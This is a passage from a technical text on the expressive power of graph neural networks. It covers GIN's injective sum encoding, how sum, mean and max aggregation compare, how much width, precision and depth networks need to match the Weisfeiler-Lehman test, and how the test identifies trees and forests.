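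Another induction shows that nodes with different colours after $t$ rounds have different vectors after $t$ layers. Let $v$ and $w$ have different colours after round $t$. If their previous colours already differed, then by induction their previous vectors differed, and an injective update gives them different new vectors. Otherwise the multisets of their neighbours' previous colours differ. Nodes with the same colour after $t-1$ rounds have the same vector after $t-1$ layers, and by induction nodes with different colours have different vectors, so the multisets of the neighbours' vectors differ too. An injective aggregation gives these two multisets different values, and the injective update then gives $v$ and $w$ different new vectors. If the colour counts of two graphs differ, so do their multisets of final vectors, and an injective readout returns different outputs.

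Injectivity is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the summing network with weights 1 and 2 gave c and x the same value after two layers, although their colours differ. It still separated trees A and B after three layers.

### Encoding a multiset as a sum

Adding the neighbours' vectors is not injective by itself. After round 1, the colours in trees A and B are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The third column of the table shows that different neighbourhoods often have the same sum of colours.

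| Node | Neighbours' colours | Plain sum | Sum after encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| z, t, v | {{2}} | 2 | 0.01 |
| p, q, r | {{3}} | 3 | 0.001 |
| y | {{1, 2}} | 3 | 0.11 |
| s, u | {{1, 3}} | 4 | 0.101 |
| c | {{1, 1, 2}} | 4 | 0.21 |
| x | {{2, 3}} | 5 | 0.011 |
| d | {{1, 2, 2}} | 5 | 0.12 |

The last column uses the encoding of Xu and colleagues, which replaces colour number $i$ by $N^{-i}$ before adding. With $N = 10$, colour 1 becomes 0.1, colour 2 becomes 0.01 and colour 3 becomes 0.001. Each decimal digit of the sum is then the number of neighbours of one colour, so 0.21 means two neighbours of colour 1 and one of colour 2. No two rows have the same sum. $N$ must be larger than the number of neighbours a node can have. With $N = 10$, ten neighbours of colour 2 would add up to 0.1, the code for a single neighbour of colour 1.

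Any other function of the multiset can be computed from such a sum, since the sum determines the multiset. Numbering the colours requires the set of possible vectors to be countable, meaning that it can be written as a list. This is true for chemical elements and whole numbers, but not for features that range over all real numbers. For those features, according to *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a node needs as many different aggregators as it has neighbours. That result applies to continuous aggregators that must work for all real inputs. A finite dataset contains only finitely many feature values, so an encoding for it always exists.

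The node's own vector needs separate treatment. Suppose a molecule consists of a carbon atom with colour 1 and code 0.1, bonded to an oxygen atom with colour 2 and code 0.01. If each atom simply added its own code to its neighbour's, both would get 0.11. Xu and colleagues first multiply the node's own code by $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is irrational. For $\varepsilon = \sqrt{2}$, carbon gets 0.251 and oxygen 0.124. Any irrational $\varepsilon$ separates two nodes with different own colours. If their totals were equal, $\varepsilon$ times the difference of their own codes, which is irrational, would equal a difference of sums of codes, which is rational.

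The GCN layer above gives the two atoms of this molecule the same vector for every choice of $W$, although the test tells them apart before its first round. Each atom has degree 1, so the layer gives weight 1/2 to its own vector and 1/2 to its neighbour's. A GCN can therefore be one round ahead of the test on one graph and behind it on another. Geerts and colleagues repair the layer by multiplying the node's own vector by an extra number between 0 and 1. Neighbour counts are whole numbers, so the fraction distinguishes the node's own colour from its neighbours' colours. Kipf and Welling had already suggested such a parameter on empirical grounds.

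Xu and colleagues turned the encoding into a practical architecture, the graph isomorphism network or GIN. Its layer is

$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(t)}\Big((1+\varepsilon^{(t)})\,h_v^{(t-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(t-1)}\Big).$$

An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is an ordinary neural network with at least one hidden layer. Each message-passing layer uses one to read off the sum and encode the result for the next layer. The first sum needs no encoding if the starting features are one-hot vectors, each with a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere, because the sum then lists how many times each feature occurs. The readout sums the node vectors separately after each layer and puts these sums side by side, so the final output also contains the information from early layers.

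A single linear map followed by ReLU, with no bias term (a constant added to the linear map's output), cannot replace the MLP. Whatever its weights, summing its outputs over the neighbours gives the same total for five neighbours of value 1 as for two neighbours with values 2 and 3.

### Choosing weights for a given graph

Morris and colleagues match the power of the 1-WL test without MLPs by choosing the weights of simple layers to suit a given graph. Their construction keeps the vectors of different colours linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

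Let each node start at 1, and let the layer add up the neighbours' vectors, multiply by a weight matrix, subtract 1 from every coordinate and replace each result by its sign (+1 if positive, −1 otherwise). The node's own vector can stay out of the sum because all nodes start with the same colour. Take the weights (0.4, 0.75) for the first layer:

- a and c have one neighbour, so they get (0.4, 0.75) − (1, 1), whose signs are (−1, −1)
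- b has two neighbours, so it gets (0.8, 1.5) − (1, 1), whose signs are (−1, +1)

The weights act as thresholds on the degree. The first coordinate is +1 if the degree exceeds 2.5, so it is −1 at every node here. The second is +1 if the degree exceeds 4/3 and −1 otherwise. The two resulting vectors are linearly independent, so some matrix turns (−1, −1) into (1, 0) and (−1, +1) into (0, 1). The second layer applies this matrix and then sums over neighbours, which gives (0, 1) at a and c, since each has one neighbour of b's kind, and (2, 0) at b.

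These are the counts that the test records in round 2. The layer then compresses each pair of counts into one number by multiplying the second count by 3, the number of nodes, and adding the first. This gives 3 for a and c and 2 for b. New thresholds again produce linearly independent sign vectors, and the procedure can repeat for as many rounds as needed. All the multiplications within a layer combine into one weight matrix. With coloured starting nodes, the construction also carries the starting vectors through every layer.

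Weights chosen for the path may not work for another graph. The first layer above gives every node (+1, +1) both in a graph where every node has degree 3 and in one where every node has degree 5, because both degrees exceed both thresholds. The test separates these graphs in round 1. Making the network follow the test there requires choosing new weights after seeing the graph. To compare two graphs, one treats them as a single graph in two parts. The same approach works for any finite collection of graphs, with more colours and therefore longer vectors. Geerts and colleagues simplified the construction, but they state that theirs also fixes the input graph first.

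For a fixed $N$, list of possible features and depth $T$, the encoding of Xu and colleagues lets the same functions follow the test for $T$ rounds on every graph whose degrees are below $N$. This gives one network for an infinite class of graphs, whereas Morris and colleagues give a network per graph. The encoding is an exact mathematical function, which a real MLP only approximates. One MLP can come close enough for a finite set of possible neighbourhoods, but this does not establish how large it must be.

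### Sum, mean and max

Many networks average the vectors of a node's neighbours or take the maximum in each coordinate, whereas GIN adds them. The difference is easy to see with red neighbours represented by (1, 0) and green ones by (0, 1).

| Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| {{red}} | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| {{red, red}} | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| {{red, green}} | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
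| {{red, red, green}} | (2, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1, 1) |
| {{red, red, green, green}} | (2, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| {{red, red, red, green, green, green}} | (3, 3) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |

The sum separates all six multisets. The mean depends only on the proportions of each kind, so it gives the third, fifth and sixth rows the same value, and the maximum depends only on which kinds occur. These limits hold for any encoding applied before the aggregation. With a suitable encoding, the mean determines the proportions and the maximum determines the set of kinds. Since the proportions determine which kinds occur, the mean is stronger than the maximum, and the sum is stronger than both.

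Xu and colleagues state the result about means slightly too narrowly. They say that two multisets with the same mean differ by a whole-number factor, but the correct condition is that they have equal proportions. The last two rows have the same mean and differ by a factor of 3/2.

If all nodes start with the same vector $h$, mean and maximum aggregation lose all information about the edges of a graph without isolated nodes. Each node has at least one neighbour and all its neighbours send the same message, so the mean or maximum is that message. Every node therefore computes its new vector from the same two inputs, $h$ and that message, and all nodes again hold equal vectors. By induction, this is true after every layer. The common vector does not depend on the graph either, so a triangle, tree A and a network of a million users all have the same vector at every node. A summing readout can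 then distinguish these graphs only by their number of nodes, and a mean readout cannot distinguish them at all.

The collapse happens only when all nodes start with the same vector and the network has no degree information. If each node starts with its degree, a network can recover the sum by multiplying the mean by that degree, but it cannot recover the sum from the maximum this way. The GCN layer as Kipf and Welling defined it also avoids the collapse, because it scales each message by the degrees of both sender and receiver instead of taking a plain mean. From equal starting values, it gave 0.955 at x and 1.075 at y.

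### A test on graphs without features

In 2018 Xu and colleagues compared the three aggregations on nine datasets, some of which contain graphs without node features. Two of the datasets consist of Reddit discussion threads. Each graph is a thread, its nodes are users, and an edge joins two users if one replied to the other. The task is to predict which community a thread comes from, out of two communities in one dataset and five in the other. Threads average about 430 nodes in one dataset and 509 in the other. Because the nodes have no features, all users start with the same vector.

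All the networks had five layers, counting the input layer. They differed in their aggregation and in whether they used an MLP or a single linear map with ReLU. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the versions with MLPs, averaged over ten splits of the data. The GIN in the table uses $\varepsilon = 0$.

| Dataset | Graphs | Starting features | Sum (GIN) | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
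| Reddit, 2 classes | 2,000 | none | 92.4 | 50.0 | not run |
| Reddit, 5 classes | 5,000 | none | 57.5 | 20.0 | not run |
| COLLAB (researchers) | 5,000 | degrees | 80.2 | 79.2 | not run |
| IMDB-BINARY (actors) | 1,000 | degrees | 75.1 | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| NCI1 (compounds) | 4,110 | node categories | 82.7 | 80.9 | 77.8 |
| MUTAG (compounds) | 188 | node categories | 89.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| PTC (compounds) | 344 | node categories | 64.6 | 66.6 | 64.6 |

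On the Reddit threads the mean network did no better than guessing. The readout on these datasets was also a mean, so the network returned the same output for every thread. Because the classes are balanced, a constant answer is right in exactly 50% of cases with two classes and 20% with five, with no variation between splits. A summing readout would have let the network use the number of users. Max aggregation would also have given a constant output, but Xu and colleagues did not run it on these datasets because their GPU had too little memory.

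They then gave the mean network the node degrees as starting features, and its accuracy rose to 71.2% and 41.3%. In principle it could now have recovered the sum, but after training its accuracy was still well below the summing network's. On graphs with features the gaps are much smaller, and on PTC the mean network was more accurate, though the results there varied by about seven points between splits. Xu and colleagues chose the training epoch that did best on the same held-out graphs whose accuracy they report, which makes all the accuracies somewhat optimistic but cannot explain a gap of 42 points.

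Xu and colleagues also found that no network fitted the training data better than a classical method that classifies graphs by their 1-WL colour counts, which is consistent with the upper bound. On the two Reddit datasets, however, GIN had higher test accuracy than the classical method, at 92.4% against 81.0% and 57.5% against 52.5%. Colour names are arbitrary labels, so the classical method treats any two different colours as equally unlike, whereas a trained network can give similar neighbourhoods similar vectors.

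### Later comparisons

Balcilar and colleagues tested how well untrained networks separate graphs. They took all 11,117 connected graphs with eight nodes, which make more than 61 million pairs, and gave each node its degree as a starting feature. Each network had three layers and about 30,000 weights. A pair counted as not separated if the outputs differed by less than 0.001 in all 100 runs with random weights. The 1-WL test failed on 312 pairs, GIN on 386, an attention network on 1,828 and GCN on 4,775. GIN's 74 extra failures may come from the threshold or from pairs that need more than three rounds. The comparison did not include plain mean or max, but attention is a weighted mean and GCN scales its messages by degree, so the ranking agrees with the theory.

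After training, the ranking depended on the task. On ZINC12K, a set of molecules with a numerical property to predict, GIN had the lowest error of the three, 0.304 against 0.332 for GCN and 0.398 for attention. On handwritten digits converted into graphs of image patches, attention reached 82.7% accuracy, GIN 75.2% and GCN 52.8%. Node features matter a great deal in these graphs, and an aggregation that merges some neighbourhoods can still be the better choice. Xu and colleagues had similarly argued that the mean loses almost nothing when features are rich and rarely repeat, and that the proportions among the neighbours often matter most in tasks such as sorting articles by subject.

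*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* reports that more powerful architectures have not displaced the sum in routine use, and principal neighbourhood aggregation, which combines several aggregators in each layer, builds on it. In November 2026, *Alleviating Limited Effectiveness and Multi-Class Collapse in Deep Graph-level Clustering* adopted GIN to group unlabelled graphs, arguing that summation guarantees an injective aggregation. That guarantee holds only after a suitable encoding. Without one, c and s in the table of trees A and B both have the sum 4, so the MLP of the preceding layer has to provide an encoding that gives them different sums.

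## How wide and precise a network must be to match the test

The encoding that packs a multiset of colours into one sum gives each colour its own group of digits. On a graph with 1,000 nodes of 1,000 different colours, the sum needs 1,000 groups of three decimal digits, or about 10,000 bits, while a standard floating-point number has 32. The equivalence between networks and the test allows numbers of any length and layers of any size, so it leaves open whether a network that fits on a computer can match the test.

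A message of width $w$ and precision $p$ consists of $w$ numbers with $p$ bits each, so each edge carries $wp$ bits per layer in each direction.

### From a thousand numbers per node to one

The construction of Morris and colleagues keeps the vectors of different colours linearly independent, so it needs as many coordinates as there are colours, and a graph with n nodes can have n colours. Aamand, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test*, cut the messages to a constant multiple of log n bits by using random weights that fail with a small probability. Amir, Gortler and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs*, then showed that one number per node is enough with a suitable smooth activation. Bravo, Kozachinskiy and Rojas (2024), in *On dimensionality of feature vectors in MPNNs*,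 found a much shorter proof. The sizes in the first two rows of the table are Aamand and colleagues' figures for the older constructions.

| Construction | Activation | Message length | Weights | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | any, in an MLP large enough to imitate the encoding | order n | independent of the graph; their number may grow like 2ⁿ | none |
| Morris and colleagues | sign or ReLU | order n | chosen for each graph; polynomially many in n | none |
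| Aamand and colleagues | ReLU | order log n bits | random, independent of the graph; a power of log n per layer | with small probability |
| Amir and colleagues; Bravo and colleagues | analytic but not polynomial | one number of unlimited precision | almost any values; a constant number per layer | none in exact arithmetic |

A first version of the random construction uses long messages and is the easiest to follow. Colours are one-hot vectors of length F, a prime larger than 2n, so summing over a node's neighbours counts how many have each colour. The layer multiplies each count by a random whole number between 0 and F − 1, adds the products and takes the remainder after division by F as the node's new colour.

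If F = 7 and the random multipliers for colours 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 1, a node with neighbours {{1, 3}} gets 3 + 1 = 4, and a node with neighbours {{2, 2}} gets 5 + 5 = 10, which is 3 modulo 7. The two values would collide only if the first and third multipliers added up to twice the second modulo 7, which has probability 1/7. In general, two different neighbourhoods collide with probability 1/F, so making F a large enough power of n makes a collision anywhere in the graph unlikely.

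To shorten the messages, each node sends about log F random bits assigned to its colour instead of a one-hot vector. For each bit position, the receiver counts how many neighbours sent a 1. Two different neighbourhoods differ in any one of these counts with probability at least 1/2, so the chance that they agree in all of them is at most about 1/F. Storing the random bits for all F colours would make the network large again, so the layer computes them from a short random seed with a pseudorandom generator. Aamand and colleagues also prove that messages of order log n bits are necessary.

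### One number per node

Linear independence is a stronger condition than the encoding needs. The number of neighbours of a given colour is always a whole number, so Bravo and colleagues require only that no combination of the colours' features with rational weights is zero unless all the weights are zero. Single numbers can satisfy this, such as the square roots of any set of primes. If red nodes hold √2 and green nodes hold √3, a neighbour sum of 2√2 + √3 ≈ 4.560 can only come from two red neighbours and one green one.

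The layer computes

$$h_v^{(t)} = a\Big(\gamma\, x_v\Big), \qquad x_v = n\,h_v^{(t-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(t-1)},$$

where $a$ is the activation and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1. A node has fewer than $n$ neighbours, so the one value that occurs at least $n$ times in $x_v$ is the node's own. The rest of the sum gives the neighbours. Nodes therefore have equal $x_v$ exactly when the test gives them equal colours.

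These new numbers may violate the condition. For example, √2, √3 and √2 + √3 are all different, but the third is the sum of the other two. The activation $a$ fixes this. Let the distinct values of $x_v$ be $x_1, \dots, x_m$, and choose rational weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$, not all zero. If $a$ is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, the sum $\lambda_1 a(\gamma x_1) + \dots + \lambda_m a(\gamma x_m)$ is either zero for every $\gamma$ or zero at only finitely many $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

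As a function of $\gamma$, the sum $\lambda_1 a(\gamma x_1) + \dots + \lambda_m a(\gamma x_m)$ isn't zero everywhere. Its $k$-th derivative at $\gamma = 0$ is $\lambda_1 x_1^k + \dots + \lambda_m x_m^k$ times the $k$-th derivative of $a$ at 0. For large $k$, the term with the largest $x_i$ that has a non-zero weight dominates the first factor, and a non-polynomial analytic function has infinitely many non-zero derivatives at 0. So each choice of weights rules out finitely many $\gamma$. There are only countably many choices of rational weights, so almost every $\gamma$ works.

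The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent meet the conditions, but ReLU doesn't because of its kink. For finite graphs without features, the factor $n$ is unnecessary. There are only countably many such graphs, so a random $\gamma$ in each layer works for all of them at once, as long as the arithmetic is exact.

Amir and colleagues say they have no bound on the number of bits. Bravo and colleagues looked for one by experiment. They drew 50 values of $\gamma$, used each in all layers of a sigmoid network, and ran the networks on two collections of 300 random graphs with 50 to 250 nodes. Between 44 and 47 of the 50 values reproduced the test's colouring on every graph in a collection. On random graphs with up to 3,000 nodes, the necessary precision grew roughly as log n.

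### A fixed ReLU network fails on some pair of small-depth trees

Most networks in use have ReLU activations and a size that does not depend on the input. In *On the power of graph neural networks*, Khalife and Basu (2023) prove that for every such network, whatever its number of layers, there are two trees of depth two whose roots get different colours from the test after two rounds but equal vectors from the network. The result holds for all piecewise-polynomial activations, which consist of finitely many polynomial pieces, as ReLU does.

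In these trees the root has m children, with degrees $k_1, \dots, k_m$, and all other nodes are leaves. After round 1 of the test, a child's colour determines its degree, and after round 2 the root's colour determines the multiset of these degrees. In a ReLU network, a child's value after one layer is a piecewise-linear function of its degree, and this function is a straight line beyond its last kink. If K is large enough, children with degrees {{K − 1, K + 1}} therefore have the same sum of values as children with degrees {{K, K}}, and the two roots have the same vector after two layers.

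More layers help a little. A child of degree k sends its value to its k − 1 leaves and receives k − 1 identical messages that depend on k, so their sum can include a k² term. The root's value can then depend on the sum of the squares, which separates the pair above. But {{K + 1, K + 5, K + 6}} and {{K + 2, K + 3, K + 7}} have the same sum and the same sum of squares, so the network still can't tell them apart as long as the values stay within one polynomial piece.

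The general proof uses counting instead of such examples. Within one piece, the root's value is a polynomial in $k_1, \dots, k_m$ that does not depend on their order. Its degree q depends on the network and the number of layers but not on m. The sum of the $k_i$, the sum of their squares, and so on up to the sum of their q-th powers determine the polynomial's value. If each $k_i$ ranges over M values, these q sums take at most a constant times $M^{1+2+\dots+q} = M^{q(q+1)/2}$ combinations of values, while there are at least $M^m/m!$ multisets of the $k_i$. When m is larger than q(q + 1)/2 and M is large enough, there are more multisets than combinations, so two different multisets have the same q sums. Khalife and Basu show that a single piece covers a region large enough for this count.

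The theorem is consistent with the ReLU constructions in the table, because those networks grow with the graph. It also has little bearing on molecules, where degrees rarely exceed four, since the trees a network cannot tell apart may need very large degrees.

Khalife and Basu prove that the exponential, the sigmoid, and the hyperbolic sine, cosine and tangent avoid the problem. For any two different trees of depth two, a single neuron with one of these activations separates the roots in two layers. With the exponential, children of degrees 2 and 4 contribute e² + e⁴ ≈ 62.0, and two children of degree 3 contribute 2e³ ≈ 40.2. By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem from number theory, different multisets of whole numbers never give the same sum of exponentials. Amir and colleagues independently proved the stronger result that any analytic, non-polynomial activation is enough to separate all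 graphs that the test separates.

They also compared activations on 600 graphs from a standard collection, using three-layer networks and three rounds of the test. Networks with analytic activations reproduced the test's colouring on all 600, even with one number per node. At that width, ReLU networks failed on only 17 graphs, and the failures fell to 7 with ten numbers per node, 5 with fifty and none with a hundred.

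### Different, but not by enough

Two outputs may differ in theory but agree in every digit a computer stores. In the 600-graph experiment, nodes with different colours typically had values about 0.1 apart, but the closest pair was about 10⁻⁷ apart.

*On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks* (Davidson and Dym, 2024) explains how depth makes this worse. Consider the multisets {{−0.01, 0.01}} and {{−0.02, 0.02}}. A smooth function is nearly linear at this scale, and the linear parts cancel because each multiset sums to zero. Summing the exponentials of the elements gives 2.0001 for the first multiset and 2.0004 for the second. The inputs differ by 0.01, but the sums differ by only 0.0003, which is on the order of 0.01².

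Davidson and Dym build trees in which this happens again at every layer. If two such trees are a small distance ε apart, the difference between the outputs, averaged over random weights, shrinks like a power of ε. With K layers, the exponent is at least $2^{K+1}$ for smooth activations and at least 1 + (K + 1)/2 for ReLU, which gives 16 and 3 for three layers. At ε = 0.1, a smooth network would give outputs about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, which is the precision limit of a 64-bit number, while a ReLU network would give outputs about 10⁻³ apart. Smooth activations are therefore worse here, although they are better in exact arithmetic.

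They then trained networks to classify such trees, which the test separates in three rounds. GIN, GCN and an attention network all scored 50%, the same as guessing. A network that sorts the neighbours' values before taking a weighted sum scored 100%, because sorting keeps differences in proportion. It gained much less on ordinary datasets. On the NCI1 compounds it scored 83.6% against GIN's 82.7%, with a spread of almost two points between runs.

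Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, makes the same complaint about expressive-power results in general, which typically show only whether two outputs differ. Sverdlov's remedy is the network from *FSW-GNN* (2024), which matches the test and keeps the distance between two outputs within constant factors of a distance between the graphs. On two synthetic tasks that require carrying information across up to 15 edges, the network kept 100% accuracy throughout.

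### One round hides a global renaming

One layer is enough for a node to collect its neighbours' colours, but a round of the test also gives a new name to each distinct pair of own colour and neighbours' colours. Two nodes must get the same name exactly when their pairs match, even if they are at opposite ends of the graph.

Suppose there are 1,000 colour names. A node with two neighbours then has about 500 million possible pairs, each made up of its own colour and its neighbours' colours. A layer with fixed weights has to map all of these to 1,000 names, so many different pairs get the same name. The layer makes a mistake on any graph that contains two different pairs with the same name. To avoid this, it needs information about which pairs occur elsewhere in the graph.

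Cui, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step*, which they revised in November 2026, work out the cost. They consider a network whose weights do not depend on the graph, which has C colour names available and must never make a mistake. There are graphs with m edges and diameter D on which its depth d must satisfy

$$d = \Omega\Big(D + \frac{m}{wp}\Big),$$

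where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". The bound assumes that log C is small compared with m.

The proof uses a problem called Equality, in which Alice and Bob each have a string of m bits and want to know whether their strings are equal. If they may never make a mistake, they must exchange order m bits in the worst case. Cui and colleagues turn this problem into a graph.

Alice writes her string into a square table with about √m rows and √m columns. Her half of the graph has one node for each row and two for each column, a 0-node and a 1-node. She connects each row node to the 0-node or the 1-node of each column, depending on the bit in that cell. She adds extra nodes so that each row or column node has a degree that no other row or column node in her half has. Finally she adds a hub next to all the row and column nodes. Bob does the same with his string, using the same degrees,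 and a single path joins the two hubs. The test then runs as follows:

1. In round 1, every row and column node gets a colour that identifies it, because its degree does.
2. In round 2, the colour of a row node records all the bits in its row.
3. In round 3, the colour of a hub records all the rows.

The two hubs therefore have the same colour after round 3 exactly when the strings are equal.

Suppose a network of depth d carries out one round without mistakes. Alice and Bob chain three copies of it. Each computes the vectors in one half of the graph, and they exchange only the messages that cross one edge of the path. That takes 2wp bits per layer, or 6dwp bits for all 3d layers. They then compare the colours of the hubs, which takes about log C more bits. This solves Equality, so 6dwp + log C must be at least of order m, which gives the term m/(wp).

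The term D comes from distance. If the 3d layers reach less than halfway along the path, the colour of Alice's hub depends only on her string, and the colour of Bob's hub depends only on his. For the two colours to match exactly when the strings match, each of the $2^m$ possible strings would then need its own colour, and C is too small for that.

The formula m/(wp) leaves out constant factors, which are large here. For a graph with a million edges and diameter 10, and messages of 64 numbers with 32 bits each (2,048 bits), it gives about 490, which suggests hundreds of layers for a single round, but the proof only rules out networks with one layer at this size. The graphs in the proof have roughly fifty edges for each bit of a string, so a million edges encode strings of only about 20,000 bits, and dividing by 6wp = 12,288 gives 1.6. At a hundred million edges, the proof rules out anything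 below about 160 layers.

A matching construction exists for a stronger kind of network, in which one node is marked and nodes can tell their edges apart. The marked node collects all the pairs along a tree, removes duplicates, sorts and numbers them, and sends the list back. This takes depth of order D + m log C/(wp). Nobody knows whether a fully anonymous network can do as well.

The bound does not apply to the networks with one number per node, which carry out a round in one layer with fixed weights and no mistakes. These networks never shorten the names. A real number has room for unlimited digits, so C is in effect infinite and the condition on log C fails.

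### Random weights, or weights for one graph

The requirements fall sharply if the network may occasionally make a mistake. The layer can then apply a random hash function to each pair and use the result as the colour. Cui and colleagues prove that one layer is enough if there are at least 3n²/(2f) possible colours, where f is the acceptable probability of failure. For 1,000 nodes and f = 1%, this comes to 150 million colours, so each colour takes 28 bits and fits into a single 32-bit number.

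For any given graph, at least 99% of the draws succeed. No single draw can succeed on all the graphs, because it would then be a network with fixed weights and no mistakes, and the lower bound would apply. The large supply of names also matters, because a random hash function with only 1,000 names for 1,000 different pairs would produce about 500 collisions. If the number of names is only proportional to n, even a random network needs a depth of order D or more on some graphs.

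One layer also suffices if the weights may depend on the graph. At most n different pairs occur in a given graph, so the weights can contain a table that names each one, and messages of log₂ n bits are enough (10 bits for 1,000 nodes). But training has to find this table, and Cui and colleagues show that if training only passes messages along the graph's edges, it needs order D/d + m/(dwp) rounds on some graphs. This bound does not apply to ordinary training, where one computer has access to the whole graph.

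All these lower bounds use specially built graphs, and Cui and colleagues leave open whether similar bounds hold on average for natural graphs. Experiments by Bravo and colleagues suggest that random graphs are much easier, since nearly every random $\gamma$ worked with moderate precision.

### Communication capacity

Loukas applied the same idea of a bottleneck to a harder task, in which the network has to name the input graph up to isomorphism. The communication capacity of a network on a given graph is the largest number of symbols that it can pass between two separate sets of nodes. If layer ℓ has messages of length $a_\ell$, node vectors of length $w_\ell$ and a shared memory of length $g_\ell$ that all nodes can read, then the capacity is at most

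$$\text{cut} \cdot \sum_{\ell} \min(a_\ell, w_\ell) \;+\; \sum_{\ell} g_\ell,$$

where "cut" is the smallest number of edges whose removal separates the two sets. Take two halves joined by one edge and a network with five layers, width 16 and no shared memory. Its capacity is 80 symbols, or 160 if we count both directions.

Loukas proves that the capacity must grow at least in proportion to n to identify every tree with n nodes, and in proportion to n² to identify every connected graph. The nodes in each half of the graph must receive enough bits to identify the other half, which has n/2 nodes, so the bound depends on how many graphs of that size are possible. There are about 2.956^v trees with v nodes, up to factors that grow more slowly, so identifying one takes about 1.56 bits per node. A general graph with v nodes has v(v − 1)/2 places for an edge, and identifying it takes almost that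 many bits.

For two halves of 500 nodes each, this is under 800 bits for trees and about 121,000 bits for general graphs in each direction. With 2,048-bit messages, the bits for a tree fit into a single message, while a general graph needs about 59 layers.

The bounds also hold on average, for example if every possible edge in each half is present with probability 1/2. They apply to networks with and without node identifiers, but only the bound for trees is relevant to anonymous networks, which cannot identify every general graph, whatever their size. The bounds assume that enough nodes can each identify the graph from their own final vectors. A readout that sums over both halves gives the halves another way to exchange information.

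Loukas tested the theory on 12 tasks, four with general graphs of 6 to 12 nodes and eight with trees of 8 to 22 nodes. Each graph consisted of two halves joined by an edge, and the network had to identify the graph. For each task Loukas trained 35 networks with GIN layers and a summing readout, one for each combination of seven depths from 2 to 8 and five widths from 1 to 16, or 420 networks in total. Every node carried a one-hot label, so these networks were not anonymous, and the 1-WL test's limit could not explain their failures.

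| Nodes in the graph | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity needed for 99% accuracy | 4 | 8 | 24 | 112 |

The capacity needed grew by a factor of 28 while the number of nodes doubled. Growth in proportion to n² would give a factor of 4, so the lower bound holds, but the networks needed much more capacity than it requires. Accuracy followed capacity more closely than depth or width alone, except where a network was too shallow for information to cross the graph. Networks with too little capacity also failed on the graphs they had trained on, so more data would not have helped. Loukas expects networks of practical size to tell apart general graphs with at most a few dozen nodes.

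## Recognising trees, and the depth it takes

An anonymous network, whatever its capacity, can recognise a tree only if the 1-WL test distinguishes that tree from every other graph. Jegelka reports that the test distinguishes any two non-isomorphic trees. The test also distinguishes every tree from disconnected graphs and graphs with cycles, so it identifies every tree. Pikhurko and Verbitsky (2010), in *Logical complexity of graphs*, trace the result to an algorithm that Edmonds devised in the 1960s.

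### A tree's unfolding comes to an end

The proof uses universal covers. A node's colour after $t$ rounds determines its cover down to depth $t$, and the cover is finite only if the node's connected component is a tree.

Let $T$ be a tree with $n$ nodes, and let $e$ be the eccentricity of a node $v$, the distance from $v$ to the node farthest from it. Rooted at $v$, $T$ has nodes at every depth down to $e$ and none at depth $e+1$. After $e+1$ rounds, the colour of $v$ records all of this, including the empty level.

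Now suppose that a node $w$ in some graph $G$ has the same colour. Its universal cover also has no nodes at depth $e+1$, so the cover is finite and the connected component of $G$ containing $w$ has no cycle. That component is a tree, so it is its own universal cover and therefore isomorphic to $T$. If $G$ has $n$ nodes, this component contains all of them, and $G$ is isomorphic to $T$.

The round that reveals the empty level is necessary. The end node of a three-node path has eccentricity 2, but after two rounds it still has the same colour as the end node of a four-node path. Their colours differ only in round 3, which reveals that the shorter path has no node at distance 3 from its end.

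The node count is necessary too, because a node's colour contains no information about other connected components of the graph. A tree and two separate copies of it have the same colours in the same proportions, so a mean readout cannot distinguish them, but a summing readout can.

The argument also holds for trees with node labels and edge weights, such as molecules without rings. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) states the correspondence between colours and unfolded trees for such graphs.

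### Forests

A forest is a graph without cycles, so each of its connected pieces is a tree. Showing that the test identifies every tree is not enough to show that it identifies every forest, because placing graphs side by side can destroy this property. *Graph Isomorphism, Color Refinement, and Compactness* (Arvind, Köbler and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a triangle next to a ring of four. The test identifies each of them separately, since each is the only graph of its size in which every node has degree 2. Together they have seven nodes of degree 2, and the test cannot distinguish them from a ring of seven.

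The unfolding of a ring never ends, so the colours don't depend on the ring's length. Trees have unfoldings that end, and counting their centres is enough to recognise them. A centre of a tree is a node with the smallest eccentricity, and that eccentricity is the tree's radius. Let $R$ be the largest radius among the trees of a forest $F$ with $n$ nodes, and suppose that a graph $G$ has the same colour counts as $F$ after $R+1$ rounds.

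1. The colour of a centre of a tree $T$ in $F$ now determines $T$ completely, so every node of $G$ with this colour lies in a copy of $T$.
2. Each copy of $T$ contains the same number of nodes of this colour, namely one, or two if $T$ has two centres that are mirror images.
3. The counts agree, so $F$ and $G$ contain equally many copies of $T$.
4. This holds for every tree in $F$. The copies in $G$ have $n$ nodes altogether, so $G$ contains nothing else.

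Arvind and colleagues prove the result differently, from a complete description of the graphs the test identifies. *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* (2018) adds that, for any graph $H$ and any forest, the test identifies their disjoint union exactly when it identifies $H$.

Some forests need all $R+1$ rounds. Two separate paths of three nodes each have radius 1, and together their degrees are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2. A path of four nodes beside a path of two has the same degrees, so round 1 does not separate the two forests. Round 2 does, because only the first forest has a node with two neighbours of degree 1.

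### Depth at every node, and depth at the readout

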